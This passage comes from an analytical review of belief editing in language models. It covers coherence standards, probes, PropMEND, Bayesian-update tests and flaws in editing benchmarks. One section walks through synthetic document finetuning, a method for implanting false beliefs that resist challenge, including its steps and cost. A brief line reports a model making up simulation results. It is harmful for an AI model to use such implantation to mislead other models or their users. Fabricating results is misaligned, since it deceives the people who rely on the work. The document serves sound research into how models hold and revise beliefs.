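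Their argument for the second requirement uses the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model gives credence 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Whichever is true, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would always score 0.50, so the incoherent pair is always worse. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that score better whichever claims are true.

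Coherence requires less than Bayes' rule does. After learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, a model could coherently represent both as American or both as Canadian. The 2024 editing paper compares edited models with Bayesian posteriors, a standard that doesn't yet apply to them, according to the companion paper. The two positions are compatible if we treat the posterior as the editor's goal, without calling a model irrational for failing to match it.

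### Probabilities and words (problem 12)

Even a model with editable beliefs can express its confidence in two ways. In Hase and colleagues' example, a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* could give that title a probability of 0.8 as its next output, or it could always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it".

Suppose an editor wants to raise this confidence to 95%. The usual method would raise the probability of the title to 0.95. But this leaves open what the model writes after the title, and it may still write that it is 80% sure. The editor could instead train the model to write "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it" every time. The probability of the whole sentence is

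P(title and comment) = P(title) × P(comment | title)

so if the sentence has probability 1, the title must have probability 1 too. Anyone who reads confidence from the output probabilities will now conclude that the model is certain.

An editor could make the two agree by giving the title a probability of 0.95 and making the comment certain to follow it. That would fix this one prompt but wouldn't settle which of the two reflects the model's credence. Hase and colleagues note that RLHF encourages models to state their uncertainty or leave it out, and that it can make output probabilities a less accurate guide to how often the model is right.

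Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read off credence from output probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and all those that dissent. The credence is then

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the assenting answers have a total probability of 0.6, the dissenting ones 0.2 and evasive replies the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p" because these also comment on the model's own confidence, and the definition should leave open whether such comments match the credence. They therefore settle problem 12 in favour of probabilities by definition. They acknowledge that the formula captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers and would fail for a model that lies.

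A model's internal activations may be a third place to look for its beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the hidden facts. For four of the five hidden quantities, the probes were more accurate than the model's stated answers. A model may not use the information a probe finds, and these models often failed to act on it. In about 95% of games, the best response to what the probes found would have earned more than the model's actual play. Editing only the stated answer could leave this internal information unchanged.

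### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoid deciding whether models have beliefs in the full sense. They ask how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and call this "belief depth". Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has had the kind of further training that Hofweber and colleagues require. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility:

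- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

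For each claim, they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. They then compared three ways of implanting the claim. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and they kept the best. For direct editing, they split each description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that, like ROME, treats a weight matrix as a memory of keys and values.

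The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 such documents, about 500 words or word-pieces each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a short tag at the top of each synthetic document, keep Llama from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with the model they used most.

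To test generality, they gave the models tasks where the claim matters but isn't mentioned. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompted models and document-trained models usually applied the implanted claims, except the egregious ones. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, and using more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is built for short facts and not for stories, but an editor usually wants to change a fact along with its consequences.

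Slocum and colleagues tested how well implanted claims held up when challenged, comparing prompting with document training. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while document-trained models mostly kept it. More thinking time made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about the implanted claims, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

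The effects of training on egregiously false claims were brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is close to what problem 9 predicts, which is that a model can hold one belief in one context and the opposite belief in another.

For the internal tests, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classed the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the egregious claims. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained the probes on implanted claims, then tested them on a claim left out of the training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but none of the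 false events set after the model's training cutoff and only two of the five set earlier. The later events are weak evidence because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The three undetected earlier events are stronger evidence because the model's training data contradicted them.

The long world descriptions supply much of the context that Hase and colleagues found missing from edit requests, such as whether a new law of gravity changes the length of the year. But the descriptions still give no good reason to believe the claim. By this measure, a false belief is deep if the model keeps it through four turns of sound criticism, though a rational agent would probably have dropped it.

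### Whether models have learned to revise (problem 11)

In Problem 11, Hase and colleagues grant that a model has coherent beliefs but question why a few steps of training on "Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*" should make it revise them sensibly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and in RLHF it learns from a fixed set of ratings. Neither requires it to revise old beliefs in light of a new fact, so they doubt that more training of the same kind will elicit an ability to do so. Some setting of the weights would give the model rationally revised beliefs, but nothing ensures that the edit will produce it.

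Hase and colleagues cite one sign that models may be able to favour reliable sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes learn more, during finetuning, from the kind of data that has proved useful for predicting other data. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find a strong one. Attributing their training documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference to how firmly the model adopted a claim. They also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's adoption of egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. A Bayesian who knew that a report was fabricated would give it no weight, so document training often makes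 a model act as if it believes a claim without anything like rational revision.

Another variation did prevent the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully again. They suspect that the training changed a role the model plays but not its usual character, which again fits the simulator view in problem 9.

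If ordinary training doesn't teach revision, perhaps special training can. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a plain weight update into one whose consequences spread. For each practice fact f, they compute the gradient of −log p(f), the change to the weights that would make the text of the fact more probable. The hypernetwork alters this gradient, and they apply the result to the language model. They then ask the updated model P questions q whose answers a follow from the fact, and train the hypernetwork to reduce

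L = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

together with a penalty for disturbing unrelated answers. After this practice, the hypernetwork needs only the text of a new fact.

RippleEdits is a dataset of edits and their consequences. On questions whose answers don't appear in the edited statement, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was correct 9.2% of the time before any edit, 12.7% after the best rival method and 22.4% after PropMEND. The PropMEND researchers also built a dataset of invented people and companies with links to real things. For example, given the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model has to name the currency of his country of birth. The table shows the percentage of such questions that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly. The scaled-up version had 30,000 practice facts instead of 4,000 and a hypernetwork more than twice the size of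 the model it edits.

| Real entities and relations in the test | No edit | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in practice | 8.0 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 59.4 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 58.6 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 51.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

When the researchers trained a smaller version of PropMEND on paraphrases of the fact instead of its consequences, its score on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. So a lack of suitable training is part of the reason edits don't spread, as problem 11 suggests. But the bottom row hardly changes with scale, which means the hypernetwork has mostly learned to spread facts along the connections it was trained on. The task is also easier because the people are invented. The model has no old beliefs about Adam Jacobson, so the edit doesn't require choosing which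 belief to give up.

### Evidence in the prompt

With the fact in the prompt, the same Qwen model answered more than half of the questions even when both the entities and the relations were new. The weights stay fixed during this kind of updating, and the model processes the new claim together with the question, any information about the source and what it already represents about the subject. A reasoning model can also work through the consequences in writing. Models may well learn to update this way by learning to predict ordinary text, which is full of people who learn something and draw conclusions from it. In a weight edit, by contrast, an algorithm outside the model changes the weights to make some text more probable, and the model need not compare the claim with anything. Unlike an update in the prompt, though, the edit lasts beyond the conversation.

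Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how well models update in the prompt. In one example, the evidence x is that a speaker prefers reading social observers, and the two hypotheses are that their favourite author is Jane Austen (c₁) or William Shakespeare (c₂). Bayes' rule requires that

log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

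The left side is how far the model moves, and the right side is how far it should move given its own probabilities for the evidence. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two sides rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. But a correlation can be high even when updates are too small, and the models listed by size moved only about 30 to 48% as far as they should have. These models were trained only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account they have no beliefs. Their probabilities still became more coherent with size, which suggests that a model can update in a fairly orderly way without aiming at truth.

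Newer models do much better when they can reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the prior probabilities and the full rules linking results to classes. Without written reasoning, the models' posteriors soon drifted far from the correct ones. With written reasoning, recent open-weight models were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian did. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up its results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

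These tests supply the priors and likelihoods, so they show that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it is given, which is easier than revising its own beliefs about the world. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing such revision with a game of Twenty Questions, scored against the model's own judgements of how well each answer fits each animal. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Sobotka and colleagues, however, found that the internal estimates of the models they probed gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and that the updates drifted away from Bayes' rule as games went on.

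Researchers could combine the two kinds of update by letting a model work out the consequences in the prompt and then training them into its weights. Gao and colleagues' two-copy training comes close to this, but it uses questions with definite answers. The results therefore don't show whether a model that reached a credence of one third by sound reasoning in a prompt would keep that credence after the training.

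## Comparing an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Several of the twelve problems lead to the same practical difficulty, which is that nobody can write down the probabilities an edited model should give. In their experiment, Hase and colleagues avoid it by building an artificial world where they can calculate those probabilities. They train a small language model on sentences about this world and fit a Bayesian reasoner to the same sentences. Then they give both the same new fact and compare the results. (The abstract of the journal version counts 13 problems where the preprint lists 12, but describes the experiment in the same words.)

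### An artificial world built from Wikidata

The names and facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Hase and colleagues chose ten relations and joined them into five pairs. In each pair, the first (upstream) fact makes some values of the second (downstream) fact more likely:

- place of education and occupation;
- place of birth and citizenship;
- playing position and sports team;
- sport and time zone;
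- kind of thing and country.

They paired relations that often occur together for the same subject, which explains odd pairs such as sport and time zone.

Every simple sentence has the form "Arthur Green occupation architect". About 20% of the facts have a known upstream fact. For these, the researchers drew the object from its distribution in Wikidata, such as the occupations of everyone who attended a given school. For the rest, they drew either the true object or a random wrong one. Each fact got ten draws, and at least six had to be the most probable object, so that every fact had a main answer to memorise. They also added sentences labelled true or false, and others that used "and", "or" and "not". The corpus covers 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens.

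The language model has 83 million parameters, about one eighteenth as many as GPT-2 XL. After five passes through the corpus, it could reproduce more than 90% of the facts.

### How the reasoner calculates its answer

The reasoner is a set of Categorical-Dirichlet models, which in practice means that it counts sentences. Suppose N sentences report where Green studied, nₒ of them name school o, and there are K possible schools. The reasoner starts with a count of 1 for each school, so its probability for o is

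P(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / (K + N)

For a downstream fact, such as Green's job, it adds up the probabilities over every possible upstream fact, here his school:

P(job | Green) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school | Green)

The sum runs over all the schools. The first factor comes from a tally shared by all subjects, such as how often people from each school are architects. Because a person's school is uncertain, the reasoner splits the evidence among the possible schools. If 80% of the sentences place Green at Harvard and 20% at Yale, his occupation counts 0.8 towards Harvard's tally and 0.2 towards Yale's.

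An edit adds extra observations of the new sentence. The reported results always use the smallest number of observations that raises the sentence's probability to at least 0.95.

In an invented example, Green may have attended school A, B or C, and of ten sentences about him, eight name A and two name B. With a starting count of one for each school, A has 9 of 13 counts and B has 3. People from A are architects with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.1, while people from B are directors with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.1. An edit then places Green at B. For the probability of B to reach 0.95, the edit's weight w must satisfy (3 + w) / (13 + w) ≥ 0.95, so w must be at least 187.

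| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 0.692 | 0.045 |
| School B | 0.231 | 0.950 |
| School C | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Architect | 0.585 | 0.132 |
| Director | 0.262 | 0.765 |

The edit doesn't mention Green's job, but his most probable job changes from architect to director. He could still be an architect, and the reasoner assigns an exact probability to that too.

### What the edits changed

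Hase and colleagues wrote 5,000 test cases. Half of the edit requests contradicted the corpus and half reinforced it. They made the edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small matrix to add to them. They limited this addition to rank one, applied it to the same kind of MLP matrix that ROME changes, and took 40 gradient steps towards the new answer.

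In the table, accuracy is how often the language model's answer matches the reasoner's most probable one. The third row gives probabilistic coherence, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the reasoner's. The last row gives the average gap between the probability the model assigns to an object as the completion of a statement and the probability that it calls the completed statement true. Each cell shows the value before and after the edit.

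| | All edits | Downstream answer should change | Edits that fix the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited sentence | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% | 100% → 97% |
| Gap on the downstream fact | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.34 → 0.59 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| True/false gap | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.54 |

The edits always worked on the edited sentence and barely affected other subjects. But when the new fact should have changed the downstream answer, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one case, an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make this change. It also didn't start treating the sentence about her new university as true.

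The fall from 97% to 1% probably occurred because the model's downstream answers stayed the same, not because the edit damaged them. A model that kept all its old downstream answers would score close to zero on cases selected because the answer should change. If such cases made up about 18% of the total, they would account for the whole fall from 93% to 76%. The gap probably rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for the same reason, since the reasoner's probabilities changed while the model's did not.

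The 97% score in the error-fixing column shows that the corrections did little harm, but it can't show that they spread to related facts. The edits in this column correct facts that the model had failed to learn although the corpus supported them. The Bayesian reasoner already held the right facts, so the edits gave it little reason to change its downstream answers, and the model's downstream answers were right before the edits.

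Even on the edited sentence, where the edit succeeded, a gap of 0.05 remained between the model's probability and the Bayesian reasoner's. One would expect this gap if the model's probability rose to nearly 1 while the reasoner's rose only to about 0.95. The experiment itself has problem 4, missing context, because the editing method received the sentence but not the weight of evidence behind it, and so had no basis for setting the probability at 0.95 rather than near 1.

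### What the comparison can't establish

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Hase and colleagues report how well the model memorised the facts, but not whether it had learned the links between them before the edit. A model could fit this corpus by memorising each person's school and job separately, without learning that one predicts the other. If so, no edit to the school could have changed the job, and the fault would lie in the original training. A simple check would be to introduce new people with only a school and see whether the model gives them suitable jobs.

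Under the reasoner's formulas, Green's predicted job depends entirely on his school, and the ten sentences about his own job count only towards the shared tallies. This is right in the artificial world, where each sentence about his job is a fresh draw from the jobs typical of his school, but it would be wrong in ordinary life. Someone who had read eight times that Green is an architect, and then learned that he went to a different school, would still think he was an architect. So the 1% shows a failure to follow the rules of the artificial world, but a real model that behaved the same way might often be right.

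The probabilities also depend on how many objects get a starting count of 1, which the paper doesn't state. The corpus contains about 20,000 different objects. If all of them got that count, eight sentences out of ten would give school A a probability of 9/20,010, or less than one in two thousand. The number was probably much smaller, because Hase and colleagues also propose a fixed weight of 1,000 for strong evidence, and with 20,000 objects that would raise school B's probability to only about 5%. The starting counts affect the accuracy figures less than the probability gaps, because adding the same count to every object changes the probabilities but mostly preserves their order.

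Before any edit, the model was already about 0.24 away from the reasoner on average, and its answers to logically related sentences didn't fit together. Hase and colleagues conclude that it never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Part of this incoherence may come from the test, though. For "and", they require that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

which holds only when A and B are independent, and their equation for "or" makes the same assumption. After the edit in the worked example, the probability that Green attended B and is a director is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The equation asks for 0.95 × 0.765, or about 0.73, so even the ideal reasoner would fail slightly. The error should usually be small, because the researchers picked the second sentence at random.

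The corpus is a more serious source of error. Its true/false labels for simple sentences are noisy, in the same proportions as the facts, while its labels for "and", "or" and "not" sentences are always correct. If eight sentences in ten support a fact, a model that learned the corpus perfectly would give 0.8 to the statement being true and 0 to its negation being true, an error of 0.2 in the negation equation. For two such facts joined by "and", it would give 1 where the equation gives 0.64, an error of 0.36. The measured averages before editing were 0.22 for "not" and 0.34 for "and". The test sentences also include false ones, for which the errors would be different, but much of this incoherence could have come from the training text.

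Hase and colleagues did not run ROME, but they argue that their fine-tuning method is very close to it and cite two studies in which such fine-tuning performed about as well. Two of ROME's safeguards also have no use here, because the artificial language has no paraphrases and no word for "is". The size of the model matters more. They grant that a larger model might do better, and say that the purpose of a formal test is to find this out.

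### Which standard of coherence to use

Hase and colleagues describe their Bayesian reasoner as one choice among many. They specified which relations depend on which, but they could have had the reasoner learn this from the data. It also treats each school separately, although people who went to Harvard and people who went to Yale may well have similar jobs. A reasoner that pooled evidence across schools would compute different posteriors from the same corpus, so the problem of background beliefs arises here too.

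In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) used a standard that avoids this choice. They trained T5 language models on synthetic text about a few entities ordered like the natural numbers, and compared each model's updated beliefs with its own earlier ones. The models were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent after further training on text they had generated. This self-consistency standard allows for any background beliefs, but a model can meet it and still be wrong about everything. Comparison with an outside reasoner can reveal such errors, but only if the researchers control all the evidence the model has seen, which is practical only in a small artificial world.

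Matching Bayes' rule exactly isn't always useful. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that language models' own rough updates often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian updates did. It attributes this to the models' inaccurate probabilistic picture of the world, since exact reasoning from a bad picture can make matters worse. The finding is a reason not to expect a real edited model to do well just because it updates correctly from its own priors, but it doesn't count against Hase and colleagues' reasoner, which gets its probabilities from the corpus rather than the model. *AGM-Bench* instead tests models against the postulates of AGM, including Success, the disputed requirement to accept whatever one is told. This removes the need for numerical priors, but it can't grade a consequence that is merely likely.

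### Tests with certain answers

Many failures of editing can be detected without comparing the model to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. For example, if an edit moves the Space Needle to London, anyone can check whether the edited model also places it in Britain, provided the fact that London is in Britain stays fixed.

*MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark of questions that combine an edited fact with others in this way. In tests that updated GPT-J with real changes in the world, every method except fine-tuning made the edits almost perfectly, but accuracy on the combined questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy recovered substantially when the edited models wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that they could state the new fact but had trouble using it without writing out the steps.

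*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced RippleEdits, found a similar failure to spread, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. RippleEdits tests six kinds of consequence, and according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on questions that need two steps. A model may fail such a question because the new fact didn't spread, but also because the edit damaged the other fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores each step separately, as well as the full question.

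Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used even simpler tests. They applied nine editing methods to chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it still continued with "English".

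On a version of CounterFact, a Llama 3 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. The researchers also reversed the test by teaching the model that the language is *not* English. When they asked for the language with ordinary prompts, the model gave the rejected answer 83.0% of the time.

They conclude that editing works by shortcuts, much as tiny pixel changes can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The design of these methods offers a more specific explanation. Like ROME, they edit the model at the last token of the subject. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore pushes towards "English" in both cases, and the rest of the network has to cancel the push when it reaches "not".

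The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of the four datasets, the nine methods gave the new answer to only 4 to 8% of negated prompts with Llama 3, compared with 65 to 78% of ordinary ones. The paper also doesn't report how unedited models complete negated prompts, so some of the failures may come from a weakness with negation that the models had before editing. Such a weakness less easily explains the failures on the reversed test, because an unedited model would have little reason to call Darrieux's language English.

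Their other test asked the edited models whether the new statement was true. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3 agreed in 76.5% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in only 31.2%, although Qwen had given the new answer to 86.0% of the original prompts. Hase and colleagues found the same split in their tiny model, where the new object became almost certain but the matching true/false judgement didn't change with it. That result, at least, doesn't depend on the model's size, but it does seem to depend on the method, since the probes in Slocum and colleagues' study mostly classed claims taught through documents as true.

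These failures come from poor editing methods rather than conceptual problems, since philosophers agree that a language can't be both English and not English. Leaving such questions out of earlier benchmarks was careless. The conceptual difficulty begins with consequences that are only probable, such as Green's job, because grading the answer requires a reasoner with particular priors.

### Scores raised by lenient testing

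Some of the reported success disappears even in tests that don't cover an edit's consequences. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers, which is the kind of test that problem 8 calls for. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with a reported 96.8%.

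The main cause was teacher forcing. In the usual test, the model receives the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts each next word. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model receives "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts "Röntgen", even if it would have started with another name. The test also stops at the length of the right answer, so it leaves out whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

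Yang and colleagues removed these aids in stages, using 3,000 questions and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results as percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. "ROME" here is a corrected version of the method, and WISE is a newer method that stores edits in added memory.

| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
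| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
| Another language model marks the answer | 78.3 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

Scores for all three methods dropped most when the model had to decide where to stop. Some of its output was false, but some was only repetition, such as Röntgen's name over and over. Repetition makes an edited model less useful but doesn't show that it holds the wrong belief, so these scores may understate how often the model adopted the new fact. Still, the measurement was careless, and the remedy is to let the model answer as it would for a user.

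A realistic test also shows that editing methods handle long sequences of edits poorly, which better scoring can't fix. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's accuracy fell to about 0.1%. Fine-tuning did best, at about 40%. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes much of fine-tuning's poor record to training on each edit until it is learned before starting the next, so that later edits disturb earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does, worked substantially better.
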